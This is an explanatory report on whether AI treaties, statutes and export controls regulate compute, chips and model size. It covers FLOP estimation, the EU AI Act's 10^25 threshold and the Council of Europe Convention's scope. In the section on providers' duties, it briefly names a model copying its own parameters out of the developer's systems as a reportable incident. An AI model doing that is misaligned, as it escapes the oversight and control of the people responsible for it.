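# Whether AI treaties and laws regulate compute, chips and model size

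## Compute, chips and model size, and the ways a law can regulate them

Regulation of compute is a small part of AI law. It covers the specialised chips used for AI, the data centres that house them, and the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Most laws and international agreements on AI concern how people use finished systems, for example to screen job applicants, and whose rights that affects. Rules on compute are also recent. The United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, identifies as the first real legal rule to sort AI models by the number of operations used to train them.

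### From the chip to the user

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations, and places these four companies near the start of the chain. Few others can do their work. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) puts a single firm's share of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, at about 86%. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside those chips, and TSMC does roughly 90% of the advanced packaging that joins the two.

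The chips go into data centres, where operators wire thousands of them into clusters that work as one machine. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out this capacity as cloud computing. A few companies are big enough to own all the compute they need, but most AI developers rent it, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports on its page *AI scaling* that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

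Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral train models on these clusters. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training data well. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge body of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Shorter rounds of post-training then teach the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills. The developer either keeps the finished parameters private and sells access to the model, or publishes them for anyone to download.

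Further down the chain, a deployer builds the model into a product, such as a hiring tool, and somebody uses it. These parties know quite different things about the risks, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Developers know how their model tends to fail but not what people will do with it. Deployers adapt it to the settings where harm occurs, often with less technical skill. Users understand their own purpose best but may know nothing about faults further up the chain.

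Calling this a chain is a simplification, and Cen and colleagues prefer the word "network". Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, so a duty on cloud providers and a duty on developers can apply to the same company.

Akimitsu also scores the layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration by adding the squares of each firm's market share, scaled so that a monopoly gets 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The most advanced chip-printing machines score 10,000, packaging 8,100, memory 4,174, cloud 1,410, and the use of frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) about 1,150. The last figure is rough because it comes from one platform that routes requests to models. A rule on the most advanced chip-printing machines needs to bind only one company, but that company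 is Dutch, and most governments have no direct authority over it. Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the upstream layers and that governments must contest them with export controls and industrial policy.

### Amounts and speeds

"Compute" can mean an amount of computation or the capacity to perform it, and legal texts use both senses. The amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the speed of a chip or cluster.

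Executive Order 14110 contained a threshold of each kind. Developers had to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster at the second threshold would reach the first in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real clusters are slower because chips wait for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to methods, gives 30–50% of peak speed as typical for large training runs, so reaching the first threshold would take about 23 to 39 days.

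Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses when it answers or acts. One answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most AI compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that lawmakers have still mostly counted training compute.

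### Six operations per parameter per token

Model scale, the size of a model, has three usual measures: the number of parameters, the quantity of training data and the training compute. A simple estimate links them:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the factor of 6 for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. On the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. The computer then measures the error in the prediction and works backward through the layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that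 it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, as an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

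6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports the same figure for the model's pre-training.

Two thresholds recur in the law, 10^25 FLOP from the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP from Executive Order 14110. The smaller model falls below both. The larger one is at nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the US one. Both models used far less compute than the largest known training run, which Epoch AI identified in mid-2026 as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it grows tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about seventeen months.

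The formula assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, according to a table in *UberWeb* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
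| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70-billion example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1% |

Trinity Large has almost as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model but was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. A law based on parameter count would treat the two models alike, but the European threshold, which is measured in FLOP, falls between them.

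The estimate is approximate even for dense models. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes a fuller count for three Llama 2 models, which came out 12%, 13% and 20% higher. Adding 20% to the 70-billion example would still leave it under 10^25, but a model closer to the threshold could cross it. Post-training adds more compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the usual six operations per parameter per token for fine-tuning on worked examples. It counts roughly ten for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out attempts and learns from their scores, because this requires two extra forward passes.

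The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, ask for compute estimates accurate only to within 30%. Their annex gives the same formula for dense models. It also allows a second method, based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak FLOP/s and the share of that peak they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

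Both methods have practical advantages for lawmakers. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training, so it can work out then whether a legal duty will apply. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) points out that a cloud company can measure heavy use of its chips without seeing the customer's model or data.

### Four degrees of reach

A law can address any of these layers of the supply chain, and this section distinguishes four degrees of force with which it can do so.

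The lowest level is silence, where the law attaches no consequence to compute, chips or model size. Utah, for instance, requires chatbots in a variety of applications to identify themselves as synthetic, however much compute went into the model. Silence is the normal result of use-based regulation, which sets rules according to what an AI system is used for. Under such rules, the same model can face strict requirements when it ranks job applicants and none when it drafts a poem.

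A law can also use compute as a trigger, to decide who owes duties that concern something else. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks) has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so its provider owes extra duties. Banking law works in a similar way. Bommasani and colleagues point to the American rule that brings closer supervision to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. The rule does not limit how large a bank may grow. Heim defends compute thresholds as a prompt for closer scrutiny, and would leave many of the effects on society to rules about use.

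A direct duty regulates the layer itself. American chip controls, for example, require sellers to get a government licence before shipping listed chips to certain destinations.

A cap limits how much compute anyone may use, own or build. For example, a treaty that banned training runs above 10^27 FLOP would set a cap.

A licence requirement is a direct duty, but it works much like a cap if the government refuses every application. Sastry and colleagues describe proposals to require a licence for any use of large amounts of compute, along with the objections that licensing would entrench big companies and encourage them to capture the regulator. The effect of such a scheme would depend on how often the regulator refused applications. Similarly, the compute figure in a law is a poor guide to how strict the law is, because 10^26 FLOP can be the point at which a developer must file a report or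 the point at which it must stop.

### Kinds of legal instrument

The legal form of a rule matters as well, because it determines whom the rule binds and how easily a government can undo it.

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods or technology leave the country. One government can impose it alone and change what companies abroad can build. The American controls of October 2022 covered AI chips and the equipment and software for making them. China has used export controls on gallium, a metal used in some chips. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and according to Akimitsu it began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024.

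An executive order is a president's instruction to the government, based on powers that the constitution or the legislature has granted. It needs no vote, and the next president can cancel it, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office.

A statute has to pass a legislature, which makes it harder to enact and to repeal. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The EU's nearest equivalent to a statute is a regulation, such as the AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. Under the Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Guidance from a regulator has less force. The Commission's guidelines on counting FLOP explain how it interprets and will enforce the Act, but they are not legally binding,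 as CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes.

States make binding commitments to one another through treaties. A state that ratifies a treaty has duties to the other parties under international law, but it usually has to pass its own legislation before companies must comply. A declaration creates no legal duty. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Signatories agreed that countries "should consider" a proportionate approach to regulation, which "could include making, where appropriate, classifications and categorisations of risk".

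## International instruments on rights, uses and principles

Most international texts on AI, like the Bletchley Declaration, contain broad commitments and no numbers. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI, does not mention compute, chips or model size in any of its 36 articles. Several non-binding texts do mention computing power, usually as something more countries should have.

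### The Council of Europe Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It started work on an AI treaty in 2019 and brought the EU and eleven non-member states into the negotiations, including the United States, Canada and Japan. China did not take part. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of a "framework" convention to a 2020 feasibility study. The study argued that detailed duties might be premature, that states would more readily accept general ones, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. A numerical limit on training would have fitted badly with that reasoning.

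The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, aims to make "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. This definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Because it depends on what a system does, it can cover both a spam filter and a frontier model, but not a chip or a data centre on its own.

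The Convention requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect dignity, equality and privacy, provide adequate transparency and oversight, and give people a way to challenge decisions that AI systems make or substantially inform. Existing law can be enough to meet these duties. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that no provision is intended to create new human rights, and that the Convention does not set out to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". On its website, it describes the Convention as a treaty that "does not regulate technology".

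Article 3 requires each party to apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the Convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which option it has chosen. Norway chose the first and Ukraine the second.

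This choice matters for compute because private companies train most of the largest models. According to Stoyanova, the first draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors, but the negotiators dropped that language in July 2023. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, cites media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave the private sector out altogether. It also objects that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report explains what "other appropriate measures" are. The explanatory report does allow voluntary measures, so a party could try to meet its duty regarding AI developers partly through a code that no company has to sign.

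The article also makes three exclusions. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

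Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, consider the severity and probability of harm, and continue throughout the system's lifecycle. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first use.

Paragraph 4 of the same article is the closest the treaty comes to a prohibition. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is only to assess, so a government could conclude that it needs no ban and still comply. A pause on training models above a certain size would also be a different kind of measure, because it would stop a model from being built regardless of its intended use.

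The first draft was stronger here as well. It sorted risks into levels and provided for bans on systems that posed unacceptable risks. Stoyanova found that these levels had disappeared by the revised draft of January 2023, and the reasons are unknown because the negotiations were confidential. Even the first draft ranked systems by risk rather than by compute.

### Could the Convention reach a training run?

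A government might conclude from the treaty and its explanatory report that it has to supervise the training of very large models. The treaty does not define "lifecycle", but the report gives the word a very wide meaning, covering "any and all activities" from a system's design to its retirement. Its examples include data collection, "model building" and the fine-tuning of existing models. The report also states that some risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", and that developers should treat safety and security as core requirements. Under Article 16 of the treaty, precautions must reflect the severity of possible harm.

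The research exclusion covers most training of new models, because a model in training is not yet available for use and training is development in the ordinary sense of the word. The exception for testing could bring some activities back into scope, such as a trial of an unfinished system on real job applicants. It is less clear whether the exception also covers training on personal data. Such training could count as a "similar activity" with the potential to interfere with privacy, but the objection would then be to the data, and it would apply equally to a small model trained on the same records.

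Babická and Giacomin criticise the exclusion for preventing an early check on whether a technology respects human rights. They note that the original draft expressly covered design and development. That history makes it harder to argue that the general word "lifecycle" in the final text requires supervision of training.

The treaty excludes unreleased systems, but the drafters considered that systems which come out of research and then become available "would need in principle to comply", including "in regard to their design and development". A developer that plans to release a model therefore has a reason to keep records and manage risks while training it. Article 16 can call for testing before first use despite the exclusion because a party can make the test a condition of release.

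How far this goes depends partly on the legal status of the explanatory report, which states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Stoyanova argues that it still counts, either as part of the context or as a supplementary aid, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties. The report is good evidence of what the drafters meant, but it cannot override the exclusion in the treaty's text.

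| Situation | Does the Convention apply? | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company buys 100,000 AI chips | It contains no duty about chips | None |
| The company trains a large model and has not released it | No, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with rights | Article 3(3) |
| The company releases the model | Yes, but the state chooses how to address the risks | Article 3(1)(b) |
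| A public hospital uses the model to rank patients | Yes, in full | Article 3(1)(a) |
| An intelligence agency trains its own model for national security | The state need not apply it | Article 3(2) |
| An army trains a model for national defence | No | Article 3(4) |

The Convention does not define "made available for use", so it is uncertain whether a model that a company uses only internally is still in development. It is also unclear when further training turns a released system into a new one. Neither answer would depend on the amount of compute used.

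One duty extends to unreleased models despite the research exclusion. Article 25(2) requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant effects on human rights, including risks that have "arisen in research contexts". A government that learned of a dangerous result from a training run might have to tell the other parties, but the article does not require companies to report such results to their governments.

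Article 22 of the Convention allows parties to grant wider protection than the treaty requires, so a government could use a compute threshold to grade its precautions. The EU already has one in the AI Act, and it has declared that it will apply the Convention to private actors through that Act. Its declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, a list that does not include training. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), in setting out how the Act matches the treaty, cites in particular the Act's prohibitions and its list of high-risk uses. The threshold is the EU's own choice, and repealing it would not obviously breach any article of the Convention.

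### Signatures and entry into force

The Convention is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories, one ratification and no date of entry into force as of 23 October 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification, by the EU, on 15 May. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026).

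Under Article 30, the treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more are needed. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, that would be 1 April 2027.

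An August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* gives 1 November 2025 as the date the treaty enters into force, after ratification by countries including the UK, France and Norway. But the Dutch database lists the UK and Norway as signatories that have not ratified, and it does not list France separately. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) also calls the EU the treaty's first party, which could not be true if other countries had brought it into force in 2025.

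The signatories include 15 Council of Europe states, along with the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China, Taiwan and South Korea, all important to the chip supply chain, have not signed. A country that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty is in force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the parties. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations, concludes that the treaty's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

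Enforcement would be light. Each party must set up or designate an independent domestic oversight body and report on its own activities within two years of joining. A Conference of the Parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Proposals for a treaty that caps compute usually include much more intrusive checks, because each side would want proof that the others were not secretly training larger models.

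### Compute as a resource to share

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, in 2019. It revised the definition of an AI system in 2023 and made further changes in 2024 to address generative AI. The principle on human rights concerns what people do with a system. The *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks for safeguards against risks from "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse".

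Compute appears in a separate part of the document, where the OECD recommends that governments help build an inclusive digital ecosystem for AI, including computing infrastructure. AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the recommendations to governments as investment in research, inclusive ecosystems and adaptable policy. The OECD does not ask anyone to limit or report a training run in them.

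The OECD paper *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* warned that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. It called this a "policy blind-spot" that could jeopardise economic goals. The concern was that countries might have too little compute, but a government that followed the advice and measured its compute would also gain some of the information needed to regulate large clusters.

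UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. In practice, it covers more of an AI system's lifecycle than the Convention does, from research through to disassembly, and it has no comparable exclusion for unreleased models. It treats hardware as an environmental matter. UNESCO asks governments and businesses to assess AI's carbon footprint, its energy use and the effects of mining its raw materials, and to reduce the damage. A data centre could attract attention under the Recommendation for its electricity use even if it ran only small models.

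The G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the product of its Hiroshima Process, comes closer to regulating frontier models. The G7 adopted it on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Both texts cover the most powerful models, but only the order set a numerical threshold. The code refers to "the most advanced AI systems" and leaves developers to work out whether they have one. Its voluntary guidelines include testing for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights (another name for a model's parameters) and servers against theft and intrusion. Without a compute threshold, the code is easier to keep current but harder to apply in borderline cases.

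At the United Nations, the main theme is unequal access. The General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024 and a China-led resolution on building AI capacity in July 2024. Both urge countries to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor states. The China-led resolution also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment. This wording is consistent with China's long-standing objection to US export controls, although it does not mention chips.

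The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, deals with computing power more directly. Governments agreed to help developing countries build high-performance computing capacity and the skills to use it. The Compact also led the General Assembly to set up two bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance regularly brings together governments and other interested parties. The panel could examine whether compute is a good guide to risk, but neither body can impose a compute threshold.

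The summit declarations shifted over time from frontier AI towards inclusion and access. At Bletchley in 2023, governments concentrated on frontier AI, which they described by its capabilities. At Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, also in terms of what models could do and the harm that might follow. A ministerial statement from the same summit did mention AI chips, but it encouraged low-power ones to save energy. The Paris statement of February 2025, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, put more emphasis on inclusion and sustainability. Wider access to AI resources had become one of the main themes by the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which produced a voluntary charter on spreading them.

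These texts treat compute mainly as a resource to share, with energy use as a secondary concern. This is probably partly because of who belongs to the forums. Most UN members have no frontier developer and little advanced hardware, so a limit on very large training runs would have little effect on them and would not give them the computing power they lack. A promise of access is also easier to agree on than a restriction, because nobody has to settle who would enforce it.

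Sharing compute more widely can conflict with controlling it. If more countries acquired large clusters, a rule on training would have to bind more governments to be effective. But poorer countries may be unwilling to accept any restriction that preserves the present distribution of chips, so an agreement could have to include a promise of access. The non-binding texts offer no such bargain. Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on the supply chain for chips and minerals, concerns hardware much more directly, but its aim is to secure supply among partners.

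### Human control in the statements of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, discussion shifted from access to control. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

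US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Even on Bessent's account, the commitment concerns how armed forces use AI, and the reported terms do not mention chips, data centres or the scale of training.

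This gap is notable because the two countries' AI policies conflict most openly over hardware. A promise of human control leaves each side free to build as much computing capacity as it can. It would also be difficult to verify, since an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. The incident channel is more concrete, but it would normally be used after something had gone wrong.

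On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. These subjects do not include hardware or model scale.

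The proposal might still lead to a compute threshold. Burnham warned of a point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, a concern about how AI is developed as much as how it is used. If the Compact came to require disclosure or independent checks before a model's release, negotiators would have to decide which developers to cover. They could base the test on training compute or measured capabilities, or leave the definition to each country, as the Council of Europe did with much of its treaty. British law may not settle the question first, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

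## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

Negotiators who wanted to base a Manchester Compact on training compute could start from a rule that has applied in the European Union since August 2025. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and developers of models in this category have extra safety and security duties.

Most of the Act regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose rather than by training compute. Chapter II prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, and Chapter III sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants. Chapter V, however, gives developers of general-purpose models duties whatever their customers do with the models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the Act as regulating systems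 by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk level, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on models.

Some of that chapter's duties apply to models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model (usually the developer that puts it on the EU market under its own name) to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

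### Presumption, notification and rebuttal

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission is supposed to specify technical tools for measuring this. The compute threshold is a shortcut, because a developer can check a model's total training FLOPs without waiting for an agreed benchmark.

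A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Providers should therefore estimate their training compute before the main pre-training run, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP would report that figure, to two significant digits, and explain how it was estimated. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring its total, because post-training could take the model over the threshold. The company can keep training while it waits for a reply to its notification, which is not an application for permission.

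The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It can use actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. It cannot rely on safeguards such as filters against misuse. In the Commission's view, a model with these filters is still a model with systemic risk, and the filters count only as part of the provider's work to reduce that risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

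This procedure could matter more as models grow. The Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that can change, and it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about a fortieth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so its developer might have a good case for rebuttal. Rebuttals could then relieve mid-sized developers without changing the threshold, although each developer would have to make its own argument. The Act ties that argument to the notification, so it is less clear what happens to a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen behind.

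### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists training compute and the number of parameters among these criteria, along with the quality or size of the dataset, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. A European Commission question-and-answer page adds scalability and access to tools.

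The duties start when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold if the provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case the duties date back to when the model first met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

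### What a provider must then do

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Reportable incidents include serious security breaches, such as the theft of model parameters or a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

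These duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin when the large pre-training run starts and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, so a company cannot restart the FLOP count by renaming a further-trained version.

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Those that do not sign it must show that their own measures are adequate, and they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The same four duties apply at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though the measures should be proportionate to the risk.

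### The power to change the number

Changing the AI Act normally takes new legislation, but the European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule made under powers the legislators have given it. Under *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt" such acts when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". It may also add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission says it could introduce further compute thresholds too.

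The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold, but these could justify either raising or lowering it. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less compute, so the threshold should fall if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, so the threshold should rise if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second aim better. There is a separate dispute about whether FLOP is a good measure for either purpose.

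### Which models and which compute count

The systemic-risk rules can apply only to general-purpose models. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and gives no number, although a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission's guidelines set an indicative test, under which a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, notes that the draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission explains that it raised the figure after dropping academic and non-profit research models from its reference examples. The eight models it now cites have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23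 FLOP to train.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models is low. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass it in a little over two days. The threshold is also only indicative. A model that used 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even below 10^23 FLOP.

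The guidelines count compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only the compute that directly updates the parameters matters. For the systemic-risk threshold, a provider must add up nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities:

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing that do not improve the model |
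| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier model whose parameters the developer merges in or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model from which the new model learns |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning |

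The exclusion of parent models could matter a great deal for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the parent has a trillion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, eighteen times the threshold. It then generates a trillion tokens of private training data, at two operations per parameter per token, for 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, including these, for 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model's legal total is 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than half the threshold. The Commission could still designate it under Annex XIII if it turned out to be very capable.

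### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have built, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself. The guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is fine-tuning that uses one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission reasons that a change this large will probably alter the model's capabilities or risks in ways the original developer could not foresee.

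Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is above the systemic-risk threshold, and a third of its total is 10^25. Each additional token costs a firm that fine-tunes the whole model 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP:

| Tokens in fine-tuning | Compute added (FLOP) | Share of original | Does the firm become a provider? |
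| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.008% | No |
| 2.1 trillion | 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No, if it knows or can estimate the original total |
| 5 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes, with the systemic-risk duties |

A firm that adapted the model for work such as insurance claims would probably be near the first row. To reach 10^25 FLOP, it would need about 5.6 million hours on H100 chips at 50% utilisation, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for nearly eight months. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

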